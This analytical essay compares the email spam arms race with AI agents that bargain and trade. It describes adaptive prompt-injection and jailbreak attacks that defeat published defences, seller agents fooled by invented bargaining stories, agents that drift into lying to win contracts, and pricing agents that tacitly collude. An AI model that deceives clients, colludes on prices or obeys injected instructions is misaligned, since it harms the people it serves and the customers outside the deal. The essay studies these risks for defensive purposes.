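Spammers could open Hotmail accounts like anyone else and use them to test their messages. A spammer would send a draft to a test account, see whether it reached the inbox, and revise it until it did. The spammer would then start the bulk mailing, and could keep watching the test accounts and change the message if it stopped arriving. This testing helps explain why spammers could adjust within a week to defences that had worked well on years of stored mail, where the messages couldn't change in response to a filter.

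*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) analysed mathematically how an attacker could learn just enough about a filter to beat it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. The paper gave efficient methods for doing this when the filter adds up a weight for each word. Naive Bayes is one such filter, because taking logarithms turns its product of probabilities into a sum.

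In a simple version of the idea, the spammer takes a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one word, and sends it to a test account. If the message arrives, that word lowers its spam score. Testing 1,000 words this way takes 1,000 messages, which would cost 8 cents at the retail price of $80 per million. Cormack (2008) notes in *Email Spam Filtering* that even a message that advertises nothing can be useful to a spammer, because a server's acceptance of it indicates that the address may be valid and gives a clue about the filter.

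Providers had an advantage too, because they could see far more mail than any spammer. Hotmail's first learning filter used mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, and it ran for many months without an update. *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite) describes how Microsoft later asked more than 100,000 volunteers to each label one random message a day. Random selection matters because people who report only mail that annoys them provide few examples of good mail. By 2007 Microsoft could train a filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour.

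Large providers receive enough labels to respond to a campaign while it is still running, although their size also makes them the most attractive targets for rehearsal. Suppose a new campaign makes up 1% of all mail. A provider that receives 100,000 labels a day will get about 1,000 from that campaign, or one every minute and a half. A company with 100 volunteers would get one a day.

### Filtering as a game

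*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled filtering as a game to find out whether a filter's designer could work out the spammer's next move and prepare for it. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added. The filter gains a point for each correct decision, loses one for each spam message it misses, and loses at least ten for each good message it blocks. Both sides know all the point values and the weights of the original Naive Bayes filter.

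The spammer looks for the change that gets a message past the filter and loses the fewest points. If the spammer can only add words, it adds the most innocent ones first. If the change would lose more than 20 points, the spammer sends the message as it is.

The improved filter works backwards from this strategy. Write *A*(*x*) for what the spammer sends in place of an original message *x*. When the filter receives a message *x*′, it estimates how likely a spammer is to have sent it by adding up the probabilities of all the originals that the spammer would have turned into *x*′:

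P(*x*′ received | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′

If a message falls just below the blocking threshold and contains several very innocent words, the improved filter gives it a higher spam score than Naive Bayes would, because spammers could have altered many of their messages to look like that.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones. When a blocked good message cost ten points, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

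| What the spammer does | Missed by Naive Bayes | Missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sends spam unchanged | 94 | not tested |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty added words thus made the ordinary filter useless, while the improved filter did about as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. The improved filter's false positives also fell from two to none when the spammer added words. This happened because a spammer in the model never sends obvious spam when an easy disguise is available, so the filter treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as legitimate and lets it through. A real spammer who was too lazy or ignorant to use a disguise would also get past it.

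The researchers also let the game continue for more rounds, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the game went on. The spammers added the most innocent words to their messages, so the filter came to associate those words with spam. The spammers then switched to other words. Once the old words were gone from spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammers returned to them. A simpler version of the game has a stable outcome, but finding it requires knowing the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side knows in practice.

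### Poisoning the training data

Retraining keeps a filter current, but it also gives an attacker a way to change it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, so the next time the filter trains, it learns that those words are signs of spam and starts to block good mail.

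The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, or 1% of the total. Each contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet posts. The filter then classified 36% of good mail as spam or "unsure". Most people would turn off a filter that did this, which is what a spammer wants. But the attack messages were so long that, when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have made this version of the attack much harder.

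A focused attack needs fewer words and is harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. In the experiment, the attacker sent 300 messages to an organisation whose filter had trained on 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words in the target message was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of targets, though this percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

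One defence against the dictionary attack tests each message before adding it to the training data. The filter trains small test versions of itself with and without the message, compares their errors on old mail, and excludes the message if it causes many more errors. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't detect the focused attack, because that attack harms only a specific message that hasn't arrived yet and so isn't in the old mail used for testing.

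### Progress or rotation?

Cormack reports a common belief that filtering methods become obsolete as fast as people invent them. He doubted it, because the filters of 2008 were "remarkably effective". Who was right depends on whether spam became harder to filter over time or merely different.

In 2010, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). SpamAssassin checks each message against hundreds of rules and adds up points for those that match. The researchers switched off rules that relied on outside information such as blocklists. They found that a release's new rules usually became less effective after it came out. For example, the January 2007 release was the best of the six on more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but on less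 than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Individual signs of spam fared very differently after a release began to check for them:

| Sign of spam | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sender's machine gives a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |

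A spammer can easily stop writing in capitals. Sending from home connections is probably a consequence of using botnets, which made sending so cheap, so a spammer can't give it up without paying more. Calais Guerra and colleagues treat signs that persist as techniques that "co-exist" with the rules against them. This partly helps filters, because a sign that spammers can't afford to remove remains useful evidence for years.

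Spammers can also return to old tricks. In 2010, the 2007 release again worked best on a growing share of spam. The researchers suggest that spammers had gone back to a tactic that the newest release no longer detected well. This is plausible because developers had removed 253 rules for that release, but a single rise in a graph is weak evidence. Stronger evidence that filters stop detecting old spam comes from a group of messages that made up 11% of the archive, mostly from before 2002. The newest release caught almost none of them. The researchers suspect that an earlier filter had dealt with this spam and that later developers stopped covering it once it became rare.

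The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-supported programme for testing search and filtering software, produced two findings that seem to conflict. Its organisers ran old and new learning filters on old and new mail, and the age of the mail made no material difference to how well the filters did. Yet filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old.

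Spam can change quickly without becoming harder to filter. Filters trained on spam from 1999 and from 2006 can be about equally good at recognising spam from their own year, even though a filter trained on last month's spam will miss some of today's. The TREC tests are not conclusive, because they used stored mail whose senders could not respond to the filters being tested. Still, newer mail was no harder to filter, which suggests that spammers were not steadily getting ahead.

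Much spam hardly changed. Calais Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan, who analysed 2,500 messages, found that most of the variation in their SpamAssassin results was unrelated to time, and concluded that the volatility of spam is a myth. In 2010, about a fifth of spam was still of a "classical" kind that even old releases of SpamAssassin caught fairly well. Some spammers use old software, and others may find that old tricks still work on enough people with bad filters. This mixture would also make the improved filter of Dalvi and colleagues risky in practice, because it assumes a single, clever opponent, while real filters face clever and careless spammers at the same time.

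Spammers seem to have rotated among tricks more than they improved, while filter developers made modest gains. By 2007, better learning methods could let through half as much spam as Naive Bayes, and providers had much more data and could train filters faster.

### Programs that evolve against each other

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) describes a similar contest under controlled conditions. A language model wrote programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which two or more programs run in the same block of computer memory and try to crash each other by overwriting instructions. The last program running wins. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

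The researchers, from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write programs and then repeatedly alter the best versions. In the first experiment, they evolved a separate opponent for each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But the average evolved program could do so against only 27.9%, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

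In the second experiment, each new program had to compete with the winners of previous rounds. Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written programs they had never faced. When programs trained only against the most recent winner, the researchers often found three that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against up to ten previous winners reduced the number of these circles by 77%.

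The evidence from spam fits this well. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, words went in and out of use because the filter learned only from the latest round. SpamAssassin's developers deleted rules for tricks that had become rare, so the filter no longer had those rules if the tricks returned. Calais Guerra and colleagues proposed combining old and new filters, and Kumar and colleagues did something similar by keeping old opponents.

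In email, though, keeping old rules takes computing time, and each rule may block some good mail. Core War has no equivalent of a false positive, because every other program in the memory is an enemy. The earlier winners in the experiment also stayed fixed, while real spammers would have kept adapting. And each new winner was a smaller part of a growing group of opponents, so the method itself caused some of the observed slowdown in change.

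Clark, in *Import AI 440*, expects the world to "look a lot like Core Wars", with millions of AI agents competing and improving under pressure. He may be right about the pressure, but most agents will have to deal with honest strangers as well as hostile ones, as email filters do, which limits how aggressive their defences can be. The Core Wars experiment is better evidence that training against old opponents helps than of how contests between agents will end.

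### Adaptation when agents face agents

Language models can now search automatically for new ways to disguise attacks. The attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reword text to fool classifiers, and the reworded text often fools models other than the one it was written to fool. A defence that stops 99% of a stored set of attacks may therefore do much worse a week after release. A more realistic test would let the attacker see each result and try again, as spammers did with their test accounts.

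Companies that replace an agent's model every few months also take the risk that SpamAssassin's developers took when they removed old rules. The new model may resist recent attacks but be vulnerable to one that nobody has used for a year. Keeping a collection of old attacks and testing each new version against all of them takes little effort, and unlike an old filter rule, a test that runs before release can't block legitimate messages.

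The advantage of seeing more traffic should also carry over to AI agents. Meta can compare suspicious messages across all its Muse accounts, while someone who runs an agent on a laptop sees only what that agent receives. But an attacker can also use a free Muse account to test attacks. If the agent's software can be downloaded, the attacker can test them without any company seeing the failed attempts.

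## Bargaining and deception between AI agents

Someone who blocks every message from a spammer loses nothing, because the spammer has nothing they want. Bargaining is different, since both agents' principals can gain from a deal. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) give an example from their research at Microsoft. A seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. A buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price per bean between $4 and $8 leaves both better off than walking away. Negotiation theorists call this range the zone of possible agreement.

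At a price of *p*, the seller gains *p* − 4 on each bean and the buyer gains 8 − *p*. The gains always add up to $4, and the price determines how the parties share it. If the seller's agent refuses to talk to strangers, the seller gives up their share of that $4. If it believes everything strangers tell it, it may sell for $2. Bargaining can also fail in a way that email filters never had to deal with. A buyer who pays $7.90 has made an honest deal that they wanted, but almost all the benefit went to the seller.

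### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could handle a whole purchase, from finding a business to paying it. Agents represented every customer and business in a simulated market, which had 33 customers and 99 businesses in its smaller version and 100 customers and 300 businesses in its larger one. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent didn't know which businesses offered these or what they charged, so it had to search, ask questions, and compare the offers it received.

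The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a meal costs $20 on average, so the customer values it at $40. If the agent finds the right meal for $18, the customer gains $22. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the full $18. The researchers call the sum of all customers' gains and losses consumer welfare.

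With an ordinary text search, agents using the leading commercial models did better than either choosing at random among businesses with the right items or choosing the cheapest of them without checking the extras. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents could evidently ask useful questions and act on the answers, but had more trouble finding the right businesses to ask.

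Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't help. The researchers suspect that long lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

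### The advantage of the first offer

In a separate test with three businesses, every model strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. The agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but in the contractor market it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of businesses in the search results had much less effect on the leading models.

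This test alone doesn't show that customers lose money. Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses to test the effect of search order, and if the offers in the speed test were also equally good, an agent had no reason to wait for more of them. The bias costs customers money when offers differ. A business can then gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price, and fraudsters can reply as quickly as honest businesses.

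The order of a list seems to affect newer models less, although it still has some effect. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 hotel choices, each presented twice, the second time with the hotels in reverse order. Five of the models, all small or old, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, but their choices differed widely. Given the same options, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measured how much extra an AI shopper would pay in response to a seller's marketing, also found a strong preference for the first option.

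Spammers never had an advantage like this, because an email that arrives first isn't much more likely to make a sale. But the bias should be easier to fix than most weaknesses in spam filters. An agent could collect offers for a minute before looking at any, or a marketplace could release all the offers at once in random order.

### What a better agent is worth

The best field evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated in a shared chat channel without asking its user to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

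Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, a random half of the participants had agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rest had agents that used Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price in the market was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

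The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily have happened by chance. The sample was small and the participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other, so the results are weak evidence about hostile markets.

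A bad deal may be much harder to notice than spam. People can see the spam in their inbox and report it, and developers used those reports to train their filters. Someone whose agent sold a bike for $38 can't know that a better agent would have got $65, so they don't complain, and the agent's developer gets no warning. Developers will therefore have to measure the quality of deals themselves.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, does that with a score from 0 to 1. In the coffee example, a buyer who paid $4 would score 1, one who paid $6 would score 0.5, and one who paid $8 would score 0. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed nearly every deal as buyers, but their scores were close to zero. In 95% of the tasks, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price. The other three bargained carefully but still got a poor deal in roughly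 90% of the tasks. Explicit instructions to work hard for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12.

The seller in these tests was always Gemini 3 Flash. The same model also got almost nothing as a buyer, even with a higher thinking setting than the seller had, so the buyers' poor results can't be due only to weaker models. The seller always opened with a price higher than the buyer could accept. After that, the buyers may have treated any price they could accept as a success.

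Companies can also train an agent specifically to bargain. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a fairly small seller model that scored 0.58 on the researchers' measure of success after such training. GPT-5.1, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 0.12. The test used the same kind of negotiation as the training, which favoured the trained model. But a retailer that makes the same kind of sale a million times would have the same advantage over a shopper's general-purpose agent, which has to buy everything from hotel rooms to bicycles.

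### Familiar tricks and unfamiliar ones

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses in their simulated market cheat by putting fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, or one of two kinds of prompt injection in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and prompt injection often got them to send every payment to the cheating business.

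This resembles email, where most spam failed at Gmail but still reached people with bad filters. Agents that use old or cheap models will probably be most at risk. However, the researchers wrote all of these tricks in advance, and people have long used most of them on each other.

In the coffee-bean study, Huang and colleagues looked for tricks that people would be unlikely to try. They gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from Soviet history to neural networks, and asked it to turn each one into about 12 bargaining strategies, for a total of around 30,000. Many were absurd. Some buyers cited treaties that don't exist, and others claimed a technical fault prevented them from paying more. Each negotiation lasted five turns, and the researchers recorded a loss when the seller accepted less than $4 per bean.

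Without these strategies, GPT-5.1 bargained against itself 1,000 times and always agreed on a price that benefited both sides. With them, sellers lost money at the following rates:

| Seller's model | Negotiations that ended in a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The models handled familiar tactics well, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority. Huang and colleagues think the strange strategies worked because nothing similar had appeared in the models' safety training, so the models tried to be helpful and went along with the story. People have used such stories too. The researchers cite a *Wall Street Journal* case in which journalists got an AI running a vending machine to give away snacks, partly by showing it fabricated documents.

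The 0.5% loss rate may understate the risk because it is an average over all the strategies. Some may work far more often than others, and a buyer who finds one of those can keep using it. A buyer loses little when an attempt fails, because the negotiation can still end in an ordinary deal. The rate also leaves out milder damage, such as a seller's price dropping from $6 to $4.10, which doesn't count as a loss.

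Spammers similarly moved on to new tricks once filters recognised the old ones. Unlike a spam filter, though, a seller can prevent these particular losses without recognising any trick. A few lines of ordinary code that reject every price below $4 would have prevented all of them, because a fake treaty has no effect on a program that only compares two numbers. But the code wouldn't get the seller a good price or help a buyer whose main risk is that the beans are bad.

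### Agents that revise their own strategy

In the coffee-bean study, the researchers told the buyers to use deceptive strategies. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would start to deceive on their own if it helped them win. Two agents competed for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one, the client needed a website in 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder was within budget but needed 21 days, while the second could finish in ten days but charged at least $6,500. Neither could honestly promise to meet the client's terms. GPT-4o played the client and was given only what the bidders wrote. A second copy of GPT-4o was also given the facts about each bidder and counted the false claims.

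All six models lied often from the start. Even when their instructions didn't mention deception, 84% to 94% of the sessions in which an agent made a single pitch contained at least one falsehood. The agents then reviewed a series of five contests and rewrote their own instructions once. After that, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its statements containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max, which had permission to deceive, went from winning 12% of contests to winning 56%.

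The starting win rates are odd. The client was supposed to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but neither bidder won more than 12% of these contests with any model. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better lies. The increase in lying is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the win rates.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deceptive strategies also transfer better to new situations. Gemini and Qwen agents that had revised their strategy towards deception in one scenario won every contest in nine others, while a Qwen agent that had revised towards honesty won 67%. But about 40% of the "honest" agents' statements still contained a falsehood, and two of the three models averaged more than five falsehoods per session. Because the experiment mainly compares two groups that both lied, it can't show that honesty loses.

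The experiment does show that a business owner could end up with a lying agent without asking for one. The neutral version of the instructions only told agents to work out why they had won or lost and to improve. Similarly, nobody at iLands decided to send Jeff Sebo 40 emails. But lying had no consequences for the agents in this experiment, because the client never found out that the website was late and other clients never heard about it. An agent that got paid only on delivery, or that needed repeat customers, would have learned something different from its results.

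### Whom to believe

In Ying and colleagues' simulation, the Bidding Arena, the client could not check what it heard. Anthropic let agents check reports by comparing several sources. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning of this, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%.

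A second experiment tested the opposite problem, in which an agent should believe a source that disagrees with everyone else. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these unshared facts together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups that used other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Discussion in those groups mostly reinforced what everyone already knew.

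Simply making agents more suspicious would help in the first experiment and hurt in the second, just as a stricter spam filter misses less spam but blocks more legitimate mail. A better filter can reduce both kinds of error, and a better model apparently can too, since Mythos 5 did best in both experiments. An agent that faces only one stranger has a harder task than the agents in either experiment, because it has no other reports to compare.

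### When the reader can act

A fraudulent email has to get past a filter and then convince a person. Suppose the filter misses 1% of fraudulent emails and 1% of the people who see one fall for it. If the two failures are independent, the fraud succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. An AI agent may both screen a message and act on it. If its screening also misses 1% of fraudulent messages, and every message it misses convinces it to pay, the fraud succeeds once in 100 attempts.

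Prompt injection makes this worse because the text doesn't need to persuade the agent of anything. A filter that scored the words in a spam message never followed instructions in the message. A language model reads its user's request and a stranger's text in the same way, so it has to work out which to obey.

A second model can check what the first one reads and does, but if both are copies of the same model, they may well make the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about software security, where the same model may write, defend and test a program. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers combined programs from five different models by majority vote. Reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

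Defences also look much stronger when the attacker can't respond to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used programs that repeatedly revised their attacks based on the results, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

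Two of the defences are meant to keep the agent focused on its user's request. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted text. A standard collection of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted succeeded more than 95% of the time. In November 2026, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* again described defences that did well on fixed tests but failed against attackers who could adapt.

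Spammers did much the same with their test accounts at Hotmail. They succeeded, but email stayed usable because Hotmail's developers adapted too. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and held each defence fixed because they wanted to know whether an attack was possible at all. A real attacker has to pay for each attempt, and the company that runs the agent may notice thousands of failed ones. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but not how much it would cost or how long an attack would keep working.

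Newer models do resist deception better, but most of the evidence comes from tricks that researchers prepared in advance. It would be unwise to give an agent unlimited access to a bank account on that basis. A spending limit, or a rule that the user must approve any new payee, still works after the agent has been fooled.

### Many agents, one model

If one agent falls for a message, others that use the same model probably will too. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of being fooled by a new message. If they fail independently, the message will fool about ten of them. If they all fail together, it has a 99% chance of fooling none of them and a 1% chance of fooling all 1,000. The average is the same, but an attacker who can test many messages will look for one that fools them all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of joint failure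 "monoculture collapse".

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how similar agents' mistakes are. They asked groups of agents questions about common misconceptions and calculated the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of independent agents in a group of *N* is then

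*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

For ten agents that used the same model, *ρ* was about 0.7, so the group was equivalent to only 1.4 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. When the agents used different models, *ρ* fell to 0.4, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The researchers traced much of the similarity to a common training step that teaches models which answers people prefer.

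These were small open models, and errors on trivia may not predict which attacks will fool an agent. But some evidence suggests that using models from different companies provides less protection than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. More capable agents may therefore be more likely to fail together, even if each one is harder to fool.

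Large email providers had a milder form of this problem. A message that got past Hotmail's filter could reach millions of inboxes, but readers reacted in different ways, and nearly all of them ignored it. A million agents that use the same model may all respond to a message by placing the same order within a minute. The model's provider can fix all of them at once, as Hotmail could by updating its filter, but the payments may have gone through by then.

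### Collusion

Besides harming each other's principals, agents can cooperate at the expense of people outside the deal. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. In such a market, sellers normally undercut each other until the price is close to what they paid. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

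The test for collusion is how high prices are, not whether they match, because competing sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured prices set by agents that used the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents could not talk to each other and were not told to collude. "Patient" agents had to maximise profit over a long period, while "short-sighted" ones had to maximise only immediate profit.

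| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A seller that cuts its price gains customers until its competitor does the same, and then both earn less. A patient agent anticipates this and keeps its price high. Earlier experiments suggest that this reasoning directly affects the price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that when Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into an agent's written reasoning and continued the experiment from there, the agent set higher prices.

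Collusion was fragile in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. It weakened when the sellers had different goals or information, and it nearly disappeared with five sellers. Mixing a larger and a smaller model didn't weaken it, because the smaller one followed the larger one's price. Anthropic reports collusion in markets with up to eight agents, but it doesn't compare their prices with a competitive benchmark, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

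The history of spam doesn't predict this collusion. Spammers competed for the same readers' attention and could have benefited from agreeing to send less, but no group of them could have enforced an agreement because anyone could become a spammer. Filters can't help against collusion, because the customer receives an honest offer for something they want, and nothing in the message shows that the price is 22% too high. A customer's agent that compares every seller in the market will find that they all charge the same price.

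The openness that made email easy to abuse is useful in a marketplace, because new sellers can undercut existing ones. A marketplace that admits only a few approved agents may have less fraud but higher prices. Its operator would have to watch prices as well as messages, and compare the prices with the sellers' costs or with prices elsewhere.

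## Blocking, sabotage and retaliation

Agents that bargain, lie or collude are still interacting with each other, whereas a spam filter cuts off contact. Filtering is a mild form of obstruction because it discards messages but leaves the spammer's machines alone. In the mid-2000s, some defenders of email decided that filtering was not enough and targeted the spammers' websites.

### Striking back at spammers

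Sending spam is almost free, but a spammer who sells something also needs a website, and heavy traffic costs the website's owner money. In late 2004, the internet portal Lycos Europe released Make Love Not Spam, a screensaver that used idle home computers to flood websites advertised in spam. iTnews' *The end of the affair* reports that 80,000 people downloaded it within a few days.

The campaign went wrong almost immediately. Major internet providers blocked its site, according to Netcraft's *Lycos ends antispam effort, denies downing spam sites*. eWeek's *Lycos Pulls Anti-Spam Vigilante Campaign* describes a target that redirected the screensaver's traffic back to Lycos. On a network operators' mailing list, Rich Kulawiec warned that nobody could beat spammers on bandwidth, because they got theirs free from infected computers. Corlett (2004), in *Make love, not spam*, replied that Lycos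 now had a botnet too. Lycos denied launching denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with so much traffic that it can't serve anyone else, but it ended the campaign that December.

Blue Security, an Israeli company, tried a more careful version. It kept a "Do Not Intrude" register of its users' addresses and gave spammers a tool for removing those addresses from their mailing lists. According to Singel (2006), in *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds*, when a user reported spam through the company's program, Blue Frog, the company first contacted the spammer, the advertised shop and their internet providers. If the spam continued, every user who had received it could automatically send the shop an opt-out request. If there was no other way to contact the shop, Blue Frog typed the request into the shop's order form.

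Peter Swire, a law professor who advised the company, argued that US law gave each person the right to send one opt-out request for each spam message received. Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute for spam policy, thought that putting the requests in order forms broke computer-crime laws. As with the iLands emails, each sender's action looked reasonable, but together they flooded the recipient.

Spammers had little money to lose by giving in to Blue Security, which had about 500,000 users. At the sales rate that Kanich and colleagues later measured for the Storm botnet, one mailing to all of those users would have brought in about $4. It could also have triggered 500,000 opt-out requests, almost 50 times the number of visits that the researchers' copy of Storm's pharmacy site got in nearly four weeks. Blue Security's chief executive, Eran Reshef, said that six of the ten largest spam operations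 had agreed to remove his users from their mailing lists.

On May 2, 2006, a spammer known as PharmaMaster attacked Blue Security. Before that, he had probably run a mailing list through the company's removal tool, compared the result with the original, and sent threats to the addresses that had disappeared. Cutts notes in *Goodbye, Blue Frog?* that Blue Security had scrambled its register so that nobody could read it, but spammers could still test whether a particular address was on it. This weakness is hard to avoid, because any tool that removes people from a list reveals whom it removed.

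PharmaMaster also used a botnet to flood Blue Security's servers, and the company's home page became unreachable outside Israel. Reshef said an employee of a major internet provider had taken a bribe to cut it off. Vijayan (2006) reported that some security experts doubted his account, and one was quoted in IDG's *Antispam Firm Blue Security Says Was Victim of Attack* (2006) as saying that nobody could make such a change unnoticed. Blue Security then pointed its web address at its blog, which was hosted by TypePad. Half an hour later, PharmaMaster attacked TypePad and took thousands of blogs offline. The wider attack hit hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers at the domain registrar Tucows. It also disrupted five large hosting companies, according to The Register's *Blue Security calls it quits after attack by renegade spammer* (2006). John Levine, chairman of the Internet Anti-Spam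 Research Group, called it irresponsible to redirect an attack at other parties.

Reshef closed the service two weeks after the attack began. He said the alternative was "a full-scale cyber-war that we just don't have the authority to start". The attack continued after the closure. Krebs (2006) reported in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down* that within hours the attackers had knocked the company's farewell message and thousands more websites offline.

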